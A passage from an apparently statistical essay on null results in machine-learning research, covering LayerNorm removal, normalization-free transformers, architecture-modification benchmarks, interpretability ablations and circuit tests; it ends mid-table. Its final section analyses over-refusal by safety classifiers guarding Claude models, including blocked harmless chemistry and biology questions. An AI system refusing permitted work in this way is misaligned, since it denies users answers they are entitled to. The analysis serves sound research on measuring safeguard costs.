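The extra training lowered the loss, and removing the division reversed part of that gain. Without the control, the removal would appear to improve every model. Each condition had only one run, but the removal raised the loss at all four sizes and on all three test sets, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the gap is less certain. Only the models without the division had the extra penalty, which may have raised their loss. On the other hand, Baroni and colleagues tuned the training schedule to make the removal work and used the same schedule for the control.

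Removing the division from XL raised the loss by 0.025 nats. That is about 18% of the 0.144-nat improvement from the fine-tuned Large model to the fine-tuned XL, which is about twice the size. Under the illustrative scaling law used earlier to set margins, offsetting this increase would take about 24% more compute.

Baroni and colleagues expected the gap to close with longer fine-tuning, but it stayed about the same. They conclude both that LayerNorm provides a small but lasting benefit and that it "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". These conclusions are compatible only if a gap of this size is insubstantial, and the paper sets no margin for what counts as insubstantial. Three of the four gaps would fall within a margin of 0.05 nats, but none would fall within 0.01.

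The average also hides a rare, severe failure. On the Pile, which is more varied and includes source code and legal documents, GPT-2 XL without the division had an average loss of 130 nats, compared with 2.4 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. Three of the 10,000 test sequences caused the difference in averages. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations that never occur in OpenWebText. The loss on a single token reached about 5 million nats.

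LayerNorm fixes the scale of the model's final vector, which limits how confident the model can be in a wrong answer and so makes extremely high losses impossible. If a fixed divisor replaces LayerNorm, an unfamiliar token can produce an enormous vector and make the model nearly certain of a wrong answer.

After Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens missing from OpenWebText, the loss on the Pile was 2.40, compared with 2.38 for the control. But the filter removed the inputs on which the change hurt performance. Tabs are common in source code and appeared more than four million times in a million Pile sequences. Most sequences with tabs caused no problems, but anyone who wanted to use the model for programming would need to know about the exceptions.

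### What GPT-2 used the division for

These experiments show that GPT-2 can learn to work without the division, but they don't show that the original model made no use of it. If the division had done nothing, Baroni and colleagues could have removed it everywhere at once, but the model needed hundreds of training steps to adapt.

Some of the reorganization is visible in GPT-2 Medium, where the first token's vector normally grows to a norm of about 3,600, far larger than those of other tokens. After the removal, its norm stayed between about 300 and 500. The model also became overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 (misprinted in the paper as 0.0019) to 0.034. Some of that rise may come from the fine-tuning, because the comparison is with the original model, which did not have it.

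A few "confidence neurons" explain part of this. They increase the length of the final activation vector without favoring any particular next token. LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between the tokens' scores and makes the model less certain. Ablating these neurons raised the original model's loss but made no difference in the model without the division. A researcher who studied only the modified model would get a null result for these neurons and could wrongly conclude that the original GPT-2 doesn't use them.

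Baroni and colleagues also found that removing LayerNorm's division from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another and measures the effect on the output. Attribution patching estimates that effect from gradients, which is much faster but can be inaccurate, and LayerNorm was a leading suspected cause of the errors. The average improvement across layers was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), meaning that the errors grew slightly. The researchers conclude that other nonlinear parts of the network are probably responsible.

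If the model's 12 layers counted as independent measurements, the 90% interval for the improvement would run from about −0.07 to +0.02, which would exclude an improvement of more than about 0.02. An improvement of 0.02 is negligible if the total error per layer is around 1, but not if it is around 0.05, so the average improvement should be reported as a fraction of the original error. Direct logit attribution, another shortcut that LayerNorm makes inexact, is a good positive control. Its error was 58% in the fine-tuned control and zero after LayerNorm was removed, so the intervention had clearly taken effect.

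### Dynamic Tanh and its successor

Zhu and colleagues trained networks without normalization from the start. They replaced each normalization layer with a function called Dynamic Tanh (DyT),

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β,

where α is one learned number per layer, and γ and β work as they do in LayerNorm. The tanh function is nearly straight around zero and always stays between −1 and 1, so it squashes extreme values without calculating an average or a standard deviation. DyT therefore still does part of the job of normalization. During training, α even stayed close to 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. When the researchers left out the squashing function, training collapsed.

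"Transformers without Normalization" reports that models using Dynamic Tanh (DyT) in place of normalization match or exceed normalized ones. It gives single scores, with no repeated seeds or intervals. On ImageNet, a large image-classification test, one vision transformer scored 82.5% with DyT and 82.3% with LayerNorm. Among the image classifiers discussed in the section on training runs, standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points. With one run of each design, that implies a 90% interval of between ±0.3 and ±1.6 points for the difference in accuracy. The ImageNet test can at least detect a bad replacement, since DyT lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 68.9% in ResNet-50, an older image classifier that uses a different kind of normalization.

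The language-model results look more convincing, but their exact agreement owes much to luck unless models this large vary much less between seeds than a smaller one did. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, and at every size both designs had the same average score on 15 tasks to three decimal places, or a tenth of a percentage point. The average score of the 3-billion-parameter baseline described at the start varied by half a point across three seeds. With that much scatter, even two identical designs would agree to a tenth of a point only about one time in nine.

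The reported losses were equal at the two larger sizes and 0.01 nats higher with DyT at the two smaller ones. The paper rounds losses to two decimals, so losses that look equal could differ by nearly 0.01. DyT's main practical attraction is speed, since it cut training time for the 7-billion-parameter model by 8.2%. In the earlier scaling-law example, undoing a rise of 0.01 nats took 9% more compute. Those figures were illustrative, but they show that a difference lost in rounding could cancel the saving.

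In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose Derf, a successor to DyT that uses a slightly different S-shaped curve. They report that Derf beats LayerNorm on images, speech and DNA, and matches it on language. In their GPT-2 experiment, the validation loss was 2.94 with LayerNorm, 2.97 with DyT and 2.94 with Derf. DyT's loss was therefore 0.03 nats higher than LayerNorm's, which casts some doubt on the claim that DyT matches normalization.

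The Derf figure may be too favorable. For DyT and Derf, Chen and colleagues tried several starting values of α from a grid of 16 combinations and reported the best validation loss. In the 300-million-parameter models described earlier, losses varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.008 nats. If losses varied as much here, and they tried all 16 combinations and all were equally good, the best loss would be about 0.014 nats below the average by chance.

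For the other kinds of data, Chen and colleagues report LayerNorm and DyT scores that match Zhu's to the precision Zhu printed. The two papers share two authors, so the scores probably come from the same runs rather than an independent replication.

Chen and colleagues also measured the loss on the training data after training. In all ten models they tested, it was lowest with normalization, higher with Derf and highest with DyT. They infer that the new functions fit the training data less closely but generalize better. If so, the advantage might disappear in large language models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times and have less opportunity to overfit. Whatever the explanation, a pattern this consistent is evidence that the layers are not interchangeable, even where the test scores match. *SCALAR* (2025), an interpretability benchmark that uses DyT, nevertheless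 treats the original claim as settled, crediting Zhu and colleagues with demonstrating that DyT can match or exceed normalization.

### Testing many modifications at once

In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer on a model with about 220 million parameters, using the same code and training recipe for each. Most of the reported gains disappeared or were no larger than the variation between seeds. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer changes and larger models.

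They trained a baseline with 1.2 billion parameters and 19 modified versions on the same 23 billion tokens, then averaged each model's scores on 12 tasks. The baseline had three runs, which averaged 48.29% with a standard deviation of 0.208 points. Two of the modified versions also had three runs, and the other 17 had one each. Six versions scored more than two standard deviations below the baseline, six scored more than two above it, and seven fell in between. (Zhao and colleagues count eight in between, because they include the baseline.)

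The claim that most modifications "do not transfer" treats those seven as failures. For a comparison of one run with three, the standard error is

0.208 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 0.24 points,

if the modified version varies as much as the baseline. With a standard deviation estimated from only three runs, the multiplier for a 90% interval is 2.92, so each interval extends about 0.7 points either way.

| Modification | What it changes | Difference (points) | 90% interval |
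| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | normalizes the inputs to attention scores; new activation function | +0.34 | −0.36 to +1.04 |
| Gated + QK-Norm | adds a gate to each attention head | +0.26 | −0.44 to +0.96 |
| Softmax-Cap | clips extreme attention scores | +0.25 | −0.45 to +0.95 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | lets the model mask distracting tokens | +0.23 | −0.47 to +0.93 |
| Value-Residual | reuses information from the first layer | +0.17 | −0.53 to +0.87 |
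| GeGLU | new activation function | +0.05 | −0.65 to +0.75 |
| DenseFormer | averages the outputs of earlier layers | −0.20 | −0.90 to +0.50 |

Six of the seven pass an equivalence test with a margin of one point. With a margin of half a point, none could pass because the intervals are too wide. Someone deciding whether to adopt a modification mainly needs to know whether it brings a worthwhile gain, and six of the seven intervals still include gains of more than half a point.

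If all the designs have the same spread, we can pool the three sets of repeated runs, which narrows the intervals to about ±0.37 points. All seven then pass with a one-point margin, and GeGLU also passes with a half-point margin. The run-count formula suggests that five runs of each design would usually be enough for a half-point margin if there is no true difference. Each run took about 16 hours on a machine with eight accelerators, so testing one modification this way would take about a week.

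Softmax-Cap is useful as an accidental control. It clips attention scores beyond ±50, but scores outside that range almost never occurred in these models, so the change did practically nothing. Its score was still 0.25 points above the baseline average, about the same as three of the other six changes.

The positive results are also less certain than they look. HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization layers, scored 0.67 points above the baseline, and Zhao and colleagues give p = 0.027 after correcting for 19 tests. But their calculation treats the baseline's mean and standard deviation as exact, when both are estimated from three runs. Accounting for this gives p ≈ 0.11 before any correction. Pooling the repeated runs lowers this to about 0.013, which still wouldn't be significant after correcting for 19 tests.

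The evidence is better for Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero. Its three runs averaged 0.9 points above the baseline (p = 0.005). Zhao and colleagues gave it two extra runs because it was among the strongest performers. Its first score could therefore have been lucky, but the other two runs averaged almost the same as the first.

### What changed at 3 billion parameters

Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the modified versions with 3 billion parameters. Two of the seven versions that had been indistinguishable from the baseline came first and third, with gains of 1.7 and 1.2 points. This is a good reason to call the earlier results undecided, but the gains are uncertain because the larger baseline had only one run. All seven versions that the researchers had picked as possible improvements beat it by at least 0.9 points, and a single unlucky baseline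 run would raise all seven differences.

Three versions failed to finish training, including HybridNorm, which broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Until shortly before each failure, its gradients looked the same size as the baseline's. HybridNorm normalizes after some layers instead of before them, which becomes less stable as networks get deeper, and the larger model had 28 layers, compared with 24 in the smaller one. Even a well-powered equivalence test on the smaller model would not have revealed the problem.

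### When loss and task scores disagree

Claims that an architecture change does no harm are often based on loss, because it takes little compute to measure and varies little between runs. In Zhao's experiments, loss was a poor measure of how much damage a change did.

| Version | Validation loss | Rise in loss | Change in average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 2.489 | – | – |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 2.4% | −16.1 points |
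| SSMax | 2.563 | 3.0% | −6.2 points |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 13% | −6.1 points |

Sigmoid Attention replaces the softmax, which makes a token's attention weights add up to 1, with a function that weighs each earlier token separately. It raises loss by 0.058 nats, about four times the difference between two trainings of the same baseline on different hardware. Under the illustrative scaling law, undoing that rise would take about 60% more compute. Zhao and colleagues argue that someone looking only at loss would place Sigmoid Attention near the baseline, but the rise looks small only as a percentage of the total loss. Someone using a sensible margin for loss would have noticed the problem, though not how severe it was.

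The 16-point drop also needs checking. Zhao and colleagues attribute it mainly to LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. The score there fell from 42% to nearly zero. They report drops of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 tasks. Together, these drops would lower the average by at most 11 points, not 16. The reported average of 32% is also roughly what guessing would produce, which is surprising for a model whose loss is so close to the baseline's.

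A mismatch in text length between training and testing could explain this. In Zhao's version of Sigmoid Attention, the model divides its attention weights by the length of the text, and every training text had 1,024 tokens. If the software used each test question's actual length, which is usually much shorter, the weights would have been far too large during testing. The test scores would then collapse while the validation loss stayed normal. Measuring the loss on short texts would show whether this happened.

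Loss and ability can diverge for other reasons too. Allen-Zhu reports that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, often has a lower loss early in training because it memorizes quickly, yet does poorly on complex reasoning. Task scores can hide differences between models at this scale, because small models can't do some tasks at all. Allen-Zhu gave models with 1.3 billion parameters three people's birth years, followed by statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the second group's birth years. All the models could only guess, so a test like this can't show whether an architecture change has made reasoning worse.

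Allen-Zhu trains models on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill. Adding a small layer that mixes information between neighboring tokens let transformers reason through two to four times as many steps on these tasks. In ordinary pretraining, some of the patterns from the artificial tasks became clear only in larger models trained on far more text.

### Is a fixed recipe fair?

Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate, schedule and other settings for every version. Shared settings may suit only one of the designs, and people have spent years tuning them for the standard transformer. LayerScale, for example, starts by multiplying each layer's contribution by 0.0001. It scored 0.9 points below the baseline, but its inventors had tuned the training settings to match that starting value. Zhao and colleagues also tested a simplified version of HyperConnections because their code could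 not support the full design, so its poor result is weak evidence about the original.

They defend this choice by arguing that tuning each version separately would bring back the problem they wanted to avoid, because researchers could make a favored design win by tuning it more. They add that Narang and colleagues tried 25 other settings for one disappointing design, and it still did worse than the baseline with 23 of them. That suggests tuning rarely fixes a bad design, but the evidence covers only one design.

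DyT shows how much the choice between a fixed recipe and retuning can matter. Zhu and colleagues kept the standard settings for most of their image models, but for LLaMA they had to add a learned multiplier after the first layer because training barely progressed without it. They also tuned the starting values of α separately for each model size, using training runs of 30 billion tokens. DyT would have looked like a failure in language models under a strictly fixed recipe. It looks equivalent to the baseline after this extra work, but the baseline received no comparable tuning.

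A fixed recipe is the right test for an engineer who wants to put a new component into an existing system without changing anything else. It cannot show that the best version of a new design is no better than the best version of the old one. Showing that requires tuning both designs with the same budget, then doing fresh runs at the chosen settings so that a lucky tuning result doesn't count as evidence.

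## Null results in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained network produces its answers, often by switching off one part and seeing what changes. When nothing changes, they may conclude that the network doesn't use that part. This conclusion can be wrong even when the experiment has thousands of test items and a very narrow confidence interval.

### How ablation and patching work

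A standard example uses GPT-2 Small and the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". The usual score is Mary's logit minus John's, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it calculates probabilities. An ablation experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record this margin.
2. Run it again, overwrite the output of one component, and let everything after it run as usual.
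3. Average the change in the margin over many prompts.

The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over a dataset (mean ablation), or its output on another prompt drawn at random (resample ablation). In activation patching, researchers choose the other prompt deliberately. For example, it might differ from the original only in who gives the drink, so that any change in the score comes from that difference. They can also copy a value from the original prompt's run into a run on the altered prompt to see how much of the correct behavior returns.

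If the margin stays the same, the experiment shows that the rest of the network gets the same score without the component's normal output. This is weaker than showing that the intact model doesn't use the component.

### When other parts compensate

In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads called name movers help write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. The heads look unimportant because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

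Testing components one at a time can therefore make the name movers seem minor, because the backups compensate for them, and the backups seem useless, because the name movers are still working. Gong and colleagues prove that single-component measurements on the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Suppose part A writes the answer, part B writes it only if A doesn't, and part C does nothing. Ablating B or C alone has no effect. Once A is ablated, ablating B removes the answer, while ablating C still has no effect.

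Their method measures each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking by ordinary single ablation and 50% for guessing. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups. The researcher has to already know which heads to remove, so the method can't find backups for a part that nobody suspects.

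Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and it also occurs in models other than GPT-2 Small. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so would be an obvious possible cause of backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated individual heads in several models and found self-repair for many heads in later layers, though it was incomplete.

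Some of this repair comes from components that were already active before the ablation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that normally lower the predicted name's score. When the name movers are ablated, these two heads lower it less. If a head adds 2 points to the margin and a suppressing head cancels half of whatever it adds, ablating the first head lowers the margin by only 1 point.

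Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights explain self-repair generally. They gradually weakened the neurons that carry a true-or-false judgment in four language models and measured the response of 81 later directions (individual neurons or combinations of them). Of these, 68 had a reliable straight-line response, whereas a backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise. Of the 68, 52 worked against the signal. The researchers had picked directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other directions. Whether self-repair comes from counterweights or from dormant backups, a small change in the score can understate what the ablated part contributes.

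### What the replacement value leaves behind

Ahmad and colleagues also show why different ablations of the same component can give different results. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one, and the difference carries the signal. For the true statement, setting the activation to 2 removes the signal, and setting it to 1 reverses it.

| Replacement for the true statement | Value | Signal that remains |
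| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | all of it |
| Dataset average, if most statements are true | 2.5 | half |
| Midpoint of the pair | 2 | none |
| Value from the matching false statement | 1 | fully reversed |
| Zero | 0 | reversed, at twice the normal strength |

Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 3 on true statements and has a different value on false ones. On a true statement, mean ablation moves the activation only halfway to its value on false statements, so the model may still answer correctly. Resample ablation could draw the activation from another true statement and remove almost nothing. Zero ablation gives the neuron a value that it may never have in normal use, so any damage could come from the strange value instead of the missing information. Before interpreting a null result, researchers should check how far the replacement moved the component between its values on matched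 true and false prompts.

### Damage from any disturbance

Information can also be spread over many components, so that removing one has little effect. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Mean-ablating one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing every block of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the single-block losses. At those ratios, if removing any one of six blocks reduced accuracy by 0.3 points, removing all six would reduce it by about 7 to 15 points.

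Kousar and Zia then asked whether even the small losses from ablating single blocks came from missing information. Ablating a block changes the network's internal state, and any change of that size might do some harm. So for each ablation, they also tested a change of exactly the same size in the same place, with its entries shuffled so that it no longer matched what the block had computed.

In the smallest MambaVision model, real and shuffled ablations did almost the same damage. Averaged over blocks, the 90% interval for the difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points, inside an equivalence margin of ±0.10. In the same test on two attention-only models, real ablations did more damage than shuffled ones, by up to 4.2 points in one and 1.0 point in the other. These positive controls show that the test can detect lost information.

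The equivalence result is limited by its margin and by averaging. Removing a single block from this model lowers performance by only 0.34 points on average, so a margin of 0.10 allows a difference of nearly a third of that loss. Averaging also lets positive and negative differences cancel. When Kousar and Zia used a measure that prevents cancellation and scales by damage, MambaVision's result for accuracy was comparable to that of one of the two control models. Removing whole groups also caused large losses, far greater than those from shuffled changes. The blocks therefore carry information that matters, and single-block ablation is a poor way to measure it.

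### When the text stays the same

A coarse outcome measure can make a null result look perfect. To test whether models reuse the information behind an answer when they explain it, Eftekharizadeh edited the internal trace of a misleading cue and checked whether the written explanation changed. For one model, the measured effect was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 cases. A bootstrap interval calculated from only zeros is [0, 0], because every resample also averages zero, and it would pass an equivalence test with any margin.

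The zeros came from greedy decoding, which hides any shift in the probabilities that leaves the most probable token unchanged. In Llama 3.2 3B, the effect on the text was zero in 1,987 of 2,010 cases, but erasing the cue's direction still shifted the probabilities 0.28% as much as changing the cue did, with an interval of 0.22% to 0.35%.

Even that shift is weak evidence that the model was using the cue, because when Eftekharizadeh repeated the analysis with a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels, it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes that use of the cue is "not established", since the model could have used it in another layer or in a form that these edits didn't reach.

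### Thresholds in automated circuit search

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly does a particular task. To find one, researchers describe the network as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, and look for the edges that matter. Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time, and deletes the edge if patching it moves the output away from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold. In one search it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small.

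Each deletion is a small claim of no effect, with the threshold as the margin. But the algorithm compares averages from a sample of prompts with the threshold and does not account for sampling error. Small effects can also add up. With a threshold of 0.001 nats, 32,000 deletions could move the output by up to 32 nats even if each one stayed within the threshold, so researchers have to compare the finished circuit with the full model.

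Backup edges cause a further problem. If either of two edges is enough for the task, deleting the first has no effect, but then deleting the second ruins the result. The algorithm keeps whichever edge it tests last, which may be the backup. An edge's absence from the circuit is therefore not evidence that the intact model doesn't use it.

The result also depends on the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that an edge's measured importance varies widely between prompts for the same task. When they resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search with faster approximate methods, the resulting circuits were often very different. They recommend reporting this instability routinely. A researcher could, for example, state how often each edge appears across the resampled searches, to show which edges were only narrowly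 excluded.

### Testing whether a circuit matches the model

Once researchers have a circuit, they often claim that it does the task as well as the full model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed formal tests for such claims, including one called an equivalence test. Let p be the probability that the circuit scores higher than the model on a random prompt. Their null hypothesis is

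|p − ½| < 0.1,

so the test assumes that the two are equivalent and looks for evidence that they aren't. A circuit passes if the test fails to reject equivalence. This is the reverse of TOST, and it makes passing easier with less data.

With 20 prompts, an exact test would reject this hypothesis only if the circuit or the model won at least 17 times. A circuit that does worse than the model on 70% of prompts would pass 89% of the time. Researchers could instead require evidence of equivalence by checking that the 90% interval for p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. This takes about 214 prompts for 80% power if the circuit and the model are evenly matched.

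In two other tests in the paper, non-rejection also counts as success. One checks whether the model's score is independent of what remains after removing the circuit, and the other checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often a bad circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests. The caption of their results table defines a check mark as rejection of the null hypothesis, but in the text a check mark means a pass.

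The negative results are better supported than the positive ones because they rest on rejected null hypotheses. All four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers failed the equivalence test, and only two artificial circuits, built into networks by hand, passed. But failing doesn't show that a circuit is much worse than the full network, because the test counts how often the circuit scores higher and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 lower on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far higher on half the prompts and far lower on the other half would pass.

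Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, using tests that a circuit passes only if the null hypothesis is rejected. The circuits for the name task and for comparing years were more faithful to the model than random circuits with up to 90% of its edges. This is good evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary, but a circuit can be more faithful than random ones and still be far from equivalent to the model.

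*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a method based on confidence intervals. The researcher first states which inputs and internal changes the claim covers, then samples from them and scores how much the circuit and model disagree on each sample, from 0 to 1. Fidelity is 1 minus the average disagreement. The researcher can claim a fidelity of 0.95, for example, only if the lower confidence limit is above 0.95. This works like a non-inferiority test, so a claim can't pass just because the sample was too small to detect disagreement.

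If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the simplest 95% interval extends

√(ln(40)/(2n))

on either side of the average. About 4,600 tests give ±2 percentage points. If the circuit disagrees with the model on 2% of them, the data support a fidelity of at least 96%. Researchers often watch results come in and stop when they look good, which invalidates an ordinary interval. Asiaee therefore offers intervals that stay valid however often someone checks. The simplest version would give about ±5 points after 4,600 tests, and a version that adapts to the observed variance cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

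The certificate applies only to the stated tests. A circuit might match the model when the researcher swaps a tenth of its internal variables but not when they swap half. Matching behavior also doesn't prove that the model uses that circuit, since different circuits can give the same outputs. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state the assumptions that connect matching behavior to mechanism. Their larger audit found no section on these assumptions in any of 30 papers, but the coders worked only from abstracts and basic publication details. A closer audit of ten papers also found no such section, though six papers discussed the assumptions in part.

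### Explanations of untrained networks

Some null results are evidence against an interpretability method rather than a component. If a method gives the same explanation for a trained network and one with random weights, the explanation can't depend on what the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested pictures that highlight the parts of an image most important to a classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. Maps from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed, while maps from two other methods, plain gradients and Grad-CAM, did change. The result rules out using guided backpropagation to explain what the randomized layers had learned. It doesn't show that saliency maps in general don't work, because some methods passed the test.

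Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the tasks could explain some of the similarity between the saliency maps of trained and random networks. If an image contains one object on a plain background, both networks may respond mainly to the object, and a correct map of either would highlight it. A fairer check would use a task on which the two networks should rely on different parts of the image.

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, and by mid-2024 they were using the method on models with billions of parameters (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, had a language model describe each feature, and tested how well the description predicted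 when the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

So a high score on this test is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned. Text has structure of its own, and a random network still responds differently to different words, so an autoencoder can find a readable feature for a single word in a trained or a random network. This doesn't mean that a trained network's features are meaningless. They may also represent more abstract ideas, which the scores don't measure. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness and including random networks as a routine baseline.

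### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly against simpler tools. The usual comparison is with a linear probe, which predicts a label from a weighted sum of the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or mislabeled examples. The autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. That year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes were better than autoencoder-based ones at detecting harmful requests of unfamiliar types, and the team moved away from autoencoder research.

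Carmichael found a similar gap when predicting a language model's errors from its activations. A probe on 24,576 autoencoder features scored 0.255, while a linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.288 with 1/32 as many inputs. One likely reason is that autoencoders are trained to reconstruct the activations, so they concentrate on directions that vary a lot, and the direction that predicted errors varied little.

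These findings rule out the claim that sparse autoencoders reliably improve the detection of concepts for which researchers already have labeled examples. They don't show that sparse autoencoders fail in general, because the experiments didn't test every use. Peng and colleagues (2025) defend the method as a way to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for, which a linear probe can't do because it needs labels. Their distinction is sound, but it replaces the original claim with a new one that needs its own baselines, such as asking a language model to suggest patterns in the same text.

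A search for a feature can also fail because the autoencoder is too small. Lin and Liu describe experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. Failing to find a feature related to deception in the smaller autoencoder is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

### An equivalence test for probes

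Carmichael's comparison of linear probes with small neural networks, discussed in earlier sections on margins and tuning, is a rare equivalence test in interpretability. Carmichael ran it to check whether linear probes were missing a signal that a more flexible probe could read. For each of ten models, Carmichael averaged the difference in score over random seeds, then applied TOST to the ten averages and found equivalence with the ±0.03 margin.

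Using one value per model was the right choice for a claim about models in general, but the test concerns only the average difference. With ten models, the 90% interval extends 0.58 standard deviations on each side of the average. If the average were zero, the test could pass with a standard deviation of up to 0.05 between models, and the differences for individual models could then exceed the margin.

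Tuning gave the neural networks an average advantage of about 0.04 across ten models, with a 90% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 calculated from the published differences. Carmichael chose the settings on separate data, so luck in the selection can't explain the gain. Only the neural networks appear to have had this extra tuning, so tuning the linear probes the same way might close some of the gap.

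The comparison is less useful for showing equivalence than for testing whether the linear probes were too weak to find the signal. In some models, the linear probes found almost no signal, with scores near 0.1. The tuned networks reached at most 0.17 on those models, still below the 0.21 that Carmichael treats as healthy, so the weakness of linear probes can't account for most of the missing signal.

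## Null results on safety interventions

People use null results about AI safety to argue that a safeguard has no downsides, that a safeguard has no effect, or that a model doesn't enable more harm than people could already do without it. Each of these claims benefits some people, who are often not the ones harmed if it is wrong.

| Claim | Who gains if people believe it | What happens if it is wrong |
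| --- | --- | --- |
| The safeguard costs nothing | The developer that built it | Users lose useful answers |
| The safeguard does nothing | Anyone who would rather not pay for it | The developer drops a protection that worked |
| The model adds no danger | The developer that wants to release it | Someone may use the model to do serious harm |

The last error is the worst because a developer can loosen an overcautious filter or restore a protection it dropped, but can't undo serious harm. A 5% error rate may therefore be acceptable for a claim about refusals but too high for a claim about danger.

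### Refusals of harmless requests

Some developers screen requests and answers with classifiers, which sometimes block harmless conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that one such system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and that this increase was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations.

An increase of 0.38 points is 19 extra refusals. The published error bars treat the refusal rates with and without the classifiers as separate proportions. If Claude refused 1% of conversations without the classifiers, that method would give a 95% interval for the increase of about −0.05 to +0.8 points, which includes zero. But both versions were tested on the same conversations, and a classifier added to a model can add refusals but not remove them. If the model's own answers stayed the same, all 19 changes went in one direction,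 which would happen by chance about once in 260,000 tries. The paired 95% interval is roughly 0.23 to 0.59 points, so the increase is small but clearly not zero.

The accompanying paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes a limit similar to a margin. During tuning, the researchers allowed at most 0.5 points of extra refusals on one set of public chatbot conversations. With a margin of 0.5 points, the system would narrowly fail a non-inferiority test on the 5,000 conversations, because the paired 90% interval reaches 0.56.

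A year later, when Anthropic had a better system, it no longer treated the same 0.38-point increase in refusals as negligible. Each description favored the system Anthropic was introducing at the time. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* lists the increase among the old system's tradeoffs and mentions users' frustration. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, write that the refusal rate and compute overhead "limited the deployment viability" of the old system.

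The new system flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of real traffic, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop from the earlier system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues also list a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which would make the drop about 32%. The 0.38% came from a system that guarded a different model, covered only chemical weapons, and counted conversations instead of queries. Neither the 87% nor the 32% cleanly measures how much the new design helped.

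An average over all traffic also hides harm to specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry-related questions. Few ordinary conversations involve chemistry, so the average can stay close to zero even if chemists lose many useful answers. Biologists had a similar problem with a later model, Claude Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

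*BioFirewall* (2026) gives intervals for one such drawback, how often each of three Claude models refused to engage when asked to screen biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless.

| Model | Harmless sequences refused (95% interval) | Toxins refused (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
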